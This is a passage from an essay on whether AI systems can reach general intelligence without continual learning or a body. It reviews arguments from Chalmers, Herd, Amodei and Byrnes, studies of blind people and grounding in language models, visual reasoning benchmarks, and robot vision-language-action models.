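A breakthrough of that size can spread fast once someone has made it. According to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, it took about four months to go from knowing that the idea behind reasoning models worked to implementing it fully. The same newsletter quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who suspects that AI systems will lack continual learning only until someone discovers "a magic trick". But anyone who relies on an undiscovered trick can no longer claim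 that only ordinary engineering remains.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a breakthrough in continual learning may be close. It says AI systems already have two superhuman memories, the knowledge in their weights and a context window that holds hundreds of pages, but lack a pathway between them. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports some progress on forgetting, describing a form of fine-tuning that let a single model learn several skills in sequence from demonstrations without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, the publication *Transformer* notes that experiments on continual learning have used models far smaller than anything a company would release, and that larger language models may forget more.

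### Extended language models

David Chalmers stated a general version of this view in a lecture about consciousness, which he published as *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023). He uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, and warns against identifying it with intelligence, which he takes to be roughly the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour.

Chalmers challenges anyone who denies that language models are conscious to name a feature, X, that the models lack and without which a system probably isn't conscious. He examines six candidates:

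- biology
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of oneself
- recurrent processing, meaning feedback loops that let internal states persist
- a global workspace, a central clearing-house through which the parts of a mind share information
- unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs instead of a series of personas

Engineers can try to build the features that critics say language models lack. Chalmers calls a language model with such additions an extended language model, or LLM+. It might take in images, run code, store memories, or control a real or virtual body. Simple versions of most of these features already existed when he wrote, so he judged every objection to language models being conscious, except perhaps the one from biology, to be "temporary rather than permanent". He put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%. He suggested a chance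 of 25% or more for extended models within a decade, based on an even chance that someone would build sophisticated systems with all the features except biology and an even chance that such systems would be conscious. He asks readers not to take the exact numbers seriously.

Chalmers ends by asking those who would remain unconvinced by a system with all these features what is still missing, and whether engineers could build that too.

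Chalmers's probabilities don't carry over to intelligence, because intelligence and consciousness may have different requirements. But his strategy works better for intelligence in one respect, because people can give the extended system a task and see whether it succeeds. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so people could still doubt whether adding the last feature had made any difference. "Temporary" could also mean a decade or two, which is the time Chalmers allowed for robust versions of the features.

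Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said much the same about intelligence. In the company's 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, he listed continual learning and visual reasoning among the weaknesses of current systems and said he saw no "fundamental blockers". For continual learning, he sketched a system that would first store new information in a searchable memory and later train it into the model, but he didn't say that anyone had made this work at full scale. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he had mentioned the lack of episodic memory, the memory for particular events, and had seen "relatively clear paths forward" for most shortcomings. Continual learning was still on his list two years later, so a shortcoming may take a long time to fix even when the way to fix it seems clear.

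Herd (2024), in *Real AGI*, makes a bolder claim about how easy the additions are. Herd, who spent more than two decades studying how the brain performs complex thought, wants to reserve the term "real AGI" for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". He thinks that adding each of these capacities to a language model is "relatively easy (compared to developing language models)". For learning, he matches four human types with things engineers can build:

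| Type of learning in people | Counterpart in a system built on a language model |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window |
| Episodic memory | Stored text that the system searches for related passages |
| Learning of facts and habits | Changes to the weights, based on experience in use |
| Learning from reward | Reinforcement learning from feedback during use |

Herd counted "one and a fraction" of the four in the systems of 2024, namely the context window and a poor version of episodic memory. He expected the additions to go well because each would rely mostly on the language model. He also expected each addition to make the others more effective. For instance, a system that learns can keep the results of a long stretch of reasoning instead of repeating it.

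Herd was right that reasoning would be straightforward to add. He said so when OpenAI's first reasoning model had only just come out, and reasoning soon became a standard feature. Much less has changed in the two rows of the table that involve learning during use, since deployed models' weights still normally stay fixed. His claim about episodic memory is hard to check because he declined to describe the improvement he had in mind, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. When readers pressed him on the word "easy", he replied that five years was well within his timeline.

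### Amodei on learning in context

In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when an AI system would be as good as a human video editor who had spent six months learning the job. Amodei based his answer on what models already do. They gain very broad knowledge and skill from pretraining and reinforcement learning, then adapt to the task at hand through in-context learning.

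Amodei places training somewhere between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. Models need trillions of words and people don't, perhaps because a network starts from random weights while a human brain starts with a great deal of structure from evolution. He finds this difference puzzling but thinks it probably doesn't matter. Once trained, a model can also learn within its context window, which he says is like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". A context window of a million words holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks.

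Amodei's main example was programming. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what a worker needs to know. Amodei replied that in such cases the context window does replace the six months. For video editing, he imagined the system gathering the record itself by going through Patel's earlier interviews and past edits, reading what viewers had posted online, and asking the staff questions. This would work for anything that people have written down or can explain, but it is less clear that it would work for a skill that comes only from practice.

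Amodei thought that these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning large numbers of AI systems that at least match Nobel Prize winners, though he wasn't certain and allowed that there might be gaps. He also saw a good chance that AI companies would solve continual learning within one or two years, and one idea he mentioned was simply to make contexts longer. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had since stayed at roughly that level, and that people reported worse results with very long ones. Amodei answered that "this isn't a research problem" and suggested that models do badly when developers train them on shorter contexts than they later have to handle. The other difficulty is that a company has to store intermediate results for every token in the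 context, which takes up scarce memory on its chips.

Longer contexts do well on two of the four tests. The method is known, and reading a longer text doesn't change a model's weights, so it cannot make the model forget. The cost is less certain. Patel thought six months of work might fill ten million or a hundred million tokens, which is ten to a hundred times the size of Anthropic's largest current window. It is also unclear how much a model would gain from the extra length, since accuracy still falls as the window fills. Amodei gave roughly even odds that AI would match Patel's editor within one to three years, a period that ends in early 2029. His company sells these systems, which is a reason for some caution about his optimism.

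### A dilemma for critics

People who think the missing properties can be added can reply to critics that each property, if defined minimally, is easy to add and often already present. If critics define a property more demandingly, it becomes hard to add, but supporters can then reply that nobody has shown that intelligence requires it.

Engineers can easily attach a camera and a gripper to a computer. They cannot build a living body that maintains itself, but the argument that intelligence requires one rests largely on a definition of cognition and on the fact that all the agreed examples of intelligence are animals. Similarly, a timer and a folder of notes make a program persistent in the minimal sense. A process that never stops is harder to provide, but it is not obvious how it would make a system more intelligent. Someone who plays chess by post and thinks about the game only when a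 card arrives does not play worse because of the gaps.

One weakness of the dilemma is that an unproven requirement may still be a real one. Chalmers's discussion of consciousness contains a useful calculation. He supposes that each of his six features has at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. If the chances were exactly one in three and independent of each other, the probability that a system lacking all six could be conscious would be

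(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09

So consciousness would be unlikely even though no single feature is more likely than not to be necessary. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Suppose that a living body, an unbroken process and changing weights each had a one in three chance of being necessary for it. If these chances were independent, the chance that intelligence needs none of the three would be (2/3)³, or about 30%. But someone who thinks intelligence requires life will probably think it requires an unbroken process too, and this overlap raises the chance that it needs none of them. One in three is only an illustration, and anyone impressed by the mathematical results of autumn 2026 may choose a much lower number.

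The dilemma also leaves out the readings between these two. A robot that could cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen would have far more than a camera and a gripper, but it would not be alive. Such a robot is hard to build, and any definition of general intelligence that includes ordinary physical work would require something like it. Critics can therefore avoid the dilemma by choosing an intermediate reading.

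This works best for continual learning. Sutton takes continual learning to mean that the weights must keep changing, and that reading is as vulnerable to the dilemma as the demand for a living body. If a system with fixed weights could learn everything that people learn, few would mind how it did so. Continual learning escapes the dilemma if it is defined only by its results. A continual learner in this sense can enter an unfamiliar field, work in it for months or years, and become an expert whose later insights build on earlier ones. People do this all the time, and any broad list of human cognitive tasks will include work that depends on it. This ability is also close to the one gap that Khoja and Hiscott could not assume business-as-usual research would close.

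Amodei emphasises that a model that starts with expert knowledge of most fields has less need to learn. That knowledge may be enough for most jobs, but it would not help in a field that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether an imitator can learn how to learn

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a language model trained by imitation cannot enter a new field in this way. His standard for continual learning is a program such as AlphaZero, which began with random weights and became an expert at board games by playing against itself. He argues that longer contexts or better notes would not provide this kind of learning, and thinks many people propose them because they mistake the problem for one of losing track of information. In his view, no set of notes could replace the twenty years it takes a 15-year-old to become a world expert, and no context window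 could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a program learning the video game Breakout by trial and error. It repeatedly adjusts its weights and gets better over a million rounds. Meanwhile a transformer watches and learns to predict its next move. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on by itself. Byrnes expects that it would not keep improving until it played far better than anything it had seen, for these reasons:

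1. The original program improved by changing its weights over a huge number of steps, each of which built on earlier ones.
2. To continue that improvement, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of further changes using only its temporary internal activity.
3. The transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, which is far too few for such a long chain of steps.
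4. The only practical way to find out what a large learning program would do after millions more steps is to run it, and that is no longer imitation.

An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the learning program, but it would need an impossibly powerful computer. Byrnes similarly concludes that a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the process by which they changed.

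Byrnes also proposes an experiment in which developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books, because the ideas build on one another and it would have to work through the whole chain each time it produced a token. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication.

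One reader replied that a language model can build up its understanding by writing. Each token it writes goes back in as input, so the conclusions of one pass through the layers are available at the start of the next. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits its own way of processing text, and continue from there. Reinforcement learning could train it to do this well. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer. The model's weights haven't changed, so it comes to the notes "with fresh eyes" every time. A student who received her own finished notes before studying the subject would still need weeks to understand them.

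The disagreement is about whether any text could explain a deep new concept to a network in a single pass. The linear algebra experiment would help to settle this, but nobody had run it when Byrnes wrote. Another reader had tried something much simpler, training a small network on runs of 50 steps to imitate a rule for choosing among options with unknown rewards. The network kept learning up to step 100. This contradicts Byrnes's title if the title is taken literally, but the rule only requires keeping track of each option's past rewards, which is very different from building concepts on top of one another.

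Byrnes distrusts the larger studies in this area because they rarely separate learning how to learn from copying what the teacher learned. Someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent may need only two tries themselves, because they have seen the opponent's weak point. A better test would cut off the training data before the teacher reaches its best play and check whether the imitator still reaches that level.

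Byrnes also cited an impression among mathematicians that language models had not come up with useful new ways of thinking about a problem. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that impression much less persuasive, but they don't settle the question. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, for example, is built from shift operators, which mathematicians have long studied.

Byrnes's argument concerns a network whose weights stay frozen. Even if he is right, it counts against longer contexts and notes but not against adding continual learning through methods that keep changing the weights. He expects someone to invent such a method eventually, but doubts that it will be a modification of today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that works more like the brain. He therefore disagrees that engineers can add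 continual learning without a new principle.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even the need for a new principle would say little about timing. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the version of the rule that fits his figures puts the chance of another within t years at

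t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so there would be an even chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there would be a 25% chance within about five years. He thinks these probabilities are too low, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. He adds that companies have little reason to pursue new approaches while larger models keep improving, and that if progress stalled, they would quickly try the proposals they already had.

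The calculation is a useful reply to the assumption that a new paradigm must be decades away, but each estimate uses a single interval and no information about the problem itself. The next advance as big as the transformer might also have nothing to do with continual learning, so the chance of getting the specific advance needed is lower than the formula suggests.

A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post objected that Byrnes's point is narrow, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The commenter suspected that models stop learning at release mainly for practical and economic reasons. Each company would need its own version of the model and would have to start again whenever it moved to a newer one. With new models arriving every few months, there may be little demand for this. If the commenter is right, continual learning could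 be added at a tolerable cost, but that is only a guess until someone shows a large model that keeps learning this way without losing its old abilities.

### Combining the parts

The argument that the missing properties can be added also assumes that they will work together. Engineers' ability to supply each one separately doesn't show that a single system can combine all three.

Suppose a household robot has a good camera, a daily schedule, a file of notes and a nightly update to its weights. It recorded in its notes that it watered the fern on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and on Saturday the camera shows yellow leaves. To help the plant, the robot has to connect the leaves with the notes, infer that it may be overwatering, wait a few days to see whether the fern recovers, and then treat similar plants differently. The robot could keep overwatering the fern even if every component passed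 its own test.

Readers of *Real AGI* raised this objection. One wrote that agency "is not sequence prediction + a few hacks" and expected the connections between subsystems to be a bottleneck, because the system would have to learn them. Herd had worked on two major projects to join the components of a cognitive architecture (a design for a whole mind) and called the experience "a nightmare". Brooks's layered robots had similar problems.

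Herd and his supporters replied that a language model makes integration easier, because it is general enough to direct other components and interpret their output. One supporter noted that language models had been used successfully to control robots. He also recalled predicting that a single model would soon handle both language and vision, when others expected this to take more than five years. By 2024 such models were common. The sceptic objected that images only gave the network another kind of token to predict.

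The case of vision partly supports both sides. Researchers combined vision with language quickly, as Herd's supporter had expected, but they did it by training networks on text and images together, so the networks did have to learn the connections. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also partly support both sides. It scored much higher when the software preserved its reasoning, so the way the parts were connected mattered a great deal, and ordinary software was enough to improve it.

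Learning over months may be harder to integrate. To train a system to use its memory, schedule and changing weights together, a developer needs examples of systems that have used all three for a long time, and few exist so far. Running thousands of copies at once would produce more examples, but it would not shorten a six-month trial in the real world.

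## Evidence from people and models on whether thinking needs senses and movement

How much engineers have to add to an AI system depends partly on what a mind can do without senses or movement. Nobody has studied a person who lacks both, so the evidence comes from people who lack one sense or most movement, from animals raised in unusual conditions, and from language models.

### What people born blind know about appearance

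The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say "marigolds are yellow" but might suppose that yellow was a texture. Colour is a useful test because only sight detects it. Someone born blind can feel that a ball is round, but has to learn about red from other people.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, compared how three groups of 16 college students understood colour names. One group had been totally blind from birth, one had lost all sight at about 15, and one had normal vision. The students judged how similar the names were, and a computer program placed them on a flat map with similar ones close together. For all three groups, the names formed a circle in roughly the order of the spectrum, from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The students born blind had learned how colours are related without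 seeing them, though the map doesn't show whether they knew which objects have which colour.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked twenty adults born blind and twenty sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. They calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 means that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that is high when people need few words and agree on them.

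| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour. They should have agreed most about it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because colour is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such inferences also produce mistakes, and half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur. They help little with colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans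 and sheep are all white.

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text and replied that the language sighted people use gives little information about animal colours either. If so, the blind participants may have lacked the information, and their poor results on colour would be weak evidence about what a person can do with information from language alone.

A later experiment by Kim and others, which Trott describes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, supports this. Blind participants agreed with each other less than sighted ones did about the usual colour of an object, but the two groups gave the same answers about how likely two objects of one kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought, for example, that two strawberries were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. Some blind participants wrongly believed that polar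 bears are black, but they understood that colour affects how much heat an animal absorbs, and explained that black fur would help in a cold climate.

Blind people may still use such knowledge differently. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they ignored colour when sorting the items into groups.

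Sight therefore seems useful for some concepts but unnecessary for thought in general. The evidence doesn't extend to a mind without any senses, because everyone in these studies could hear, touch and move. Their brains had also adapted to blindness, so they differed from sighted people in more than the lack of sight. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the part of the brain that handles vision in sighted people responds to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for understanding complicated sentences.

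### Children who never walk, and kittens that could not steer

Stephen Hawking lost his movement as an adult, so children who never had much movement are a better test of whether development requires it. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Untreated children with type 2 learn to sit but never to walk, and their arms are weak. If infants needed to crawl and handle objects to develop reasoning, these children should fall far behind.

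Children whose muscles are too weak for normal movement don't seem to be less intelligent as a result. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy. Their average scores were in the normal range and similar to those of their siblings and other healthy children. Some had a milder form and could walk, so the average doesn't describe only the most disabled. The evidence is much weaker for type 1, in which infants never sit up. Many of these children cannot speak or point clearly, so a low test score may reflect the difficulty of answering.

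Even a child with type 2 can look around, move their fingers a little, and ask someone to bring a toy closer. The results therefore show that reasoning can develop normally with very little movement, but not that it can develop with none. These children also have working senses and a living body, which is all the enactive view requires.

Held and Hein's experiment with pairs of kittens suggests that movement matters more for vision. For about three hours a day, one kitten in each pair walked around a carousel while the other rode in a basket. They spent the rest of their time in darkness. Afterwards, the kittens that had ridden did not stretch out their paws when carried towards a table or blink at an approaching object, and they walked onto glass above a steep drop as readily as onto glass above a shallow one. The kittens that had walked responded normally in all three tests.

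After two days of moving freely in a lit room, however, the passive kittens also behaved normally. So they had missed some practice, but could make up for it quickly. The tests all measured how the kittens used sight to guide movement, a skill most likely to benefit from practice at moving. They did not measure anything like reasoning, so the findings are compatible with the results for children who cannot walk.

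### Colours and directions in models trained on text

Language models trained only on text can report that strawberries are red, place red closer to orange than to green, and draw rough outlines of objects, according to experiments reviewed in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues). Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) used small text grids to show a model what a direction word such as "left" meant, then checked whether it could apply "right" correctly in a similar grid. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded with words it had been shown no examples of.

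This fits Harnad's idea that a system needs direct contact with the world for only a few words and can learn other words from how they relate to those. The model had already learned from text how directions relate to each other, and a few examples were enough to connect them to the grid. But the grid was also text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could find its way around a room.

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours manufactured objects, such as a book of fairy tales or an instruction manual, were likely to have. On average, individual blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 with the mean answers of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. All three gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful.

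The researchers then looked at pairs of objects with similar shapes and compared how many more colours each group gave to one than to the other. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of the blind participants (0.60), but not reliably with those of the sighted participants (0.23). One would expect this if sighted people partly relied on memories of particular books and boxes, while the blind participants and the model had to infer the answer. Blind people learn language while living among objects they can touch and hear, so the result doesn't mean that they are like language models.

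### How researchers compare words in models and in people

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They began with ratings that psychologists had already collected. In one collection, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they were. In another, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced what a word stands for through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The word "flower", for instance, has one score for smell and another for actions with the torso.

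Xu and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,400 words, using almost the same instructions. They had to change "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because the original wording kept producing replies that the models had no body.

GPT-4's ratings of all the words correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. Because people disagree with each other, the researchers also checked whether each model matched individual people at least as well as the people matched one another. In 16 of 28 cases outside the senses and movement, they found no sign that the model did worse. The same was true in 4 of 24 cases for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these were GPT-4's.

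Comparing one scale at a time can miss how the scales combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance also count. The researchers therefore treated each word's ratings as a point in space and calculated the distance between every pair of words:

d(x, y) = √Σₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²

Here xₖ and yₖ are the ratings of words x and y on scale k. If the model and a person arrange concepts alike, words that are far apart for one should be far apart for the other, so the researchers correlated the model's distances with each person's. Agreement was again best on scales unrelated to the senses or movement. For OpenAI's models it was clearly worst on movement, while Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

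Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people write less about how they move than about what they see, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation would support a need for embodiment, and the ratings cannot distinguish between them. The study also covered only English words, and its four main models date from 2023. More importantly, it measured how well a model predicts what people say about their experience, not how well it thinks. A person who has never skied might guess badly how much skiers use their ankles but still reason well about the price of ski holidays.

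Wu, Conde and colleagues showed in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) that a model can close much of the gap without new senses. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words, and the correlation between its distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation to 0.58. It also improved the model's ratings of movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

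So a poor match with people's ratings is weak evidence that a system needs a body. A good match may also mean less than it seems to. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings improved much less, and on five of the eleven scales they did not improve at all. Training on ratings may therefore have mostly taught the model to give ratings. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the model was still learning from their experience.

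Models may find people's free answers harder to match than their ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list whatever properties an abstract word brings to mind, and found a large and consistent gap between people's answers and those of 21 language models. Earlier studies it cites found that models can approximate people's ratings of how words relate to emotion, the senses and movement. Models may therefore have some of this knowledge without using it as people do, much like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them.

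### Whether images help with anything except images

If thinking depends on senses, a model that learns from pictures should become better at reasoning in general, not only at describing pictures. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which they believed had learned from images and text, with the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The newer models' ratings matched people's ratings better, mainly on scales connected with sight, such as how easy something is to picture. A scale's connection with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much the match improved for OpenAI's models, and about 26% for Google's.

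These figures suggest that images help with visual concepts and much less with others, but the comparison cannot show that images caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways and OpenAI has not published the details. Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text. In a further check by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's before Wu and colleagues trained it further.

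In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared several language models with copies of the same models that had been further trained on images, testing both using only text. The questions required knowledge of which things are kinds of others, for example that a dog is an animal. The copies trained on images often answered more of them correctly, but further tests found no significant difference in the two versions' knowledge of these categories. Training on images seemed to help the models apply knowledge they had already learned from text.

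That benefit is outside vision, but it is modest and concerns categories of mostly visible things. It doesn't show that images would help with a proof or a legal argument. An older study that Trott describes also found that the benefit depends on the concept. Its model used both text and pictures to predict which words people consider similar, and did best when it relied mainly on pictures for concrete words and on text for abstract ones. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, still consider it an open question when models with sensory input do better than models without it.

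### Easy questions about pictures

Today's leading models accept images, but they are better at reasoning than at interpreting images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with only details changed within each group, and 58% of the questions include an image.

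On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Even a model with an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each attempt would get all 16 answers right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85).

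Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers given by the 18 models, according to a language model that classified the mistakes. A second model's classification gave 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the questions include images, so visual mistakes would be common even if images were no harder than text. But the models did do worse on images. By the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text and 64% to 89% on questions with images.

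Extra reasoning did little to help with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on mathematics and procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If a model has misread which way an arrow points, reasoning for longer won't correct the mistake.

People showed the opposite pattern. In a larger set of draft questions, they were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematics and procedures, at 76%. The models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. People and models did not answer the same set of questions, so only the order of each group's scores can be compared. Still, the order is some evidence against Brooks's view that reasoning has to be built on good perception, because these models have become excellent at reasoning while their sight remains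 unreliable.

The weakness may not last. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on vision by the strict measure and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%, though neither has a body. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. And it doesn't show that people are more reliable, because nobody measured how consistently they would answer repeated versions of a question. People's single answers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions they were given from the final set.

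Like the kitten in the basket, the models could not control what they saw. They received each picture once and had no tools, so they could not enlarge the part with the mugs and check again, whereas a person can move their eyes to whatever they need to see. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from this lack of control, which software could fix.

### An experiment that could settle more

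People who differ in their senses also differ in their brains and upbringing, and commercial models differ in almost everything. Researchers could get a clearer answer by training several models from scratch with the same design, the same text and the same amount of computation. The models would differ only in what they received besides text:

- nothing
- images and video that match the text
- the same images and video paired with the wrong text, to check whether the extra data helps regardless of its meaning
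- control of a simulated body with sensors
- recordings from that body's sensors, without any control over it, like the passive kitten

Every model would then take the same text-based tests. Some questions would be about colour, touch and movement, and some about abstract subjects such as contracts or probability. Others would require the model to work out an unfamiliar system of ideas in which each step depends on the last.

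If senses and movement are only useful for some concepts, the text-only model should do worse than the others on colour, touch and movement and about as well on everything else. If they are required for thought, it should also do badly on the abstract questions and the unfamiliar system, and more text should not help. If it catches up when given more text, that would mean senses make learning faster but are not necessary. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers find no measurable difference between models with and without grounding, they have little basis for saying that grounding matters to their questions.

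If the text-only model did well, the one remaining objection would be that people with senses wrote the text. Answering it would take another model that never receives human language and learns only from something like formal mathematics or games with invented rules. If that model learned to reason about many unrelated systems, its success would refute the claim that thought requires senses or movement. If it failed, the cause could equally be a lack of senses or a lack of teachers.

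## Connecting language models to robot bodies

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Like Brooks, he pointed out that evolution has had far longer to work on perception and movement than on abstract thought. He believed abstract thought feels hard to us only because it is new to our species.

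People now call this Moravec's paradox, and it still describes AI quite well. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's best robot model screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts, according to company figures reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026). By December, language models had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The leading way to close this gap is to take a language model that also accepts images and train it further to output movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

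### From a picture to a movement

Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot to clear the table after dinner. Software cuts each picture from the robot's cameras into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format that the language model uses for words. The model also receives the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. It has already learned from web text and captioned images what plates look like and that dirty ones belong in the sink. Engineers have two main ways to get movements from the model.

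One approach is to treat movements as words. In RT-2, which Google announced in 2023, each movement consists of eight whole numbers. The first ends the task, three move the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. All but the first take one of 256 values. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way in a single step, for example, neighboring values are about 0.4 mm apart. The model predicts these numbers one token at a time, as it would text. This requires almost no change to the language model, but it is slow. The largest version of RT-2 managed only one to three movements a second.

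The other way is to attach a separate action generator. The company Physical Intelligence did this in π0, a model from 2024 that produces 50 movements at once. The generator starts with random numbers in place of the 50 movements and improves them in ten small steps:

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here A is the current draft of the movements, o is what the pretrained model extracts from the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and v is a network that outputs the direction to change the draft. To train v, engineers mix a person's recorded movements with random noise and have the network predict the direction from the noise to the recording. The finished movements are smooth and precise because they don't have to fit into 256 steps.

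Clearing a table takes several minutes, so these systems also need a plan. In π0.5, the successor to π0, the same network first writes a short instruction for the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that works out the steps, passes each one to the action model, and tracks progress until the task is finished.

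The parts run at very different speeds. Utomo notes that the streaming version of Google's planner accepts at most one image a second. An action model such as π0.5 issues up to 50 commands a second, and a conventional controller in the arm adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second to carry them out.

If a fork slips out of the gripper and lands on the table, the action model may reach for it again, because the next images show it lying there. If the fork falls on the floor, the planner has to recognise that the step has failed and choose a different one. Judging how a task is going is still a weak point. In Google's tests, ER 2 judged from video whether a task had succeeded and was right 82.4% of the time, but it correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached only 57.4% of the time.

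### What the web teaches a robot, and what it doesn't

RT-2 was the first large model of this kind. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls it the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained it on a mixture of web images with accompanying text and demonstrations recorded by people steering robots in office kitchens. On familiar tasks it did about as well as its predecessor. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In one demonstration, a version of the model was told that a nail needed hammering and picked up a rock, although nobody had shown it a rock used that way.

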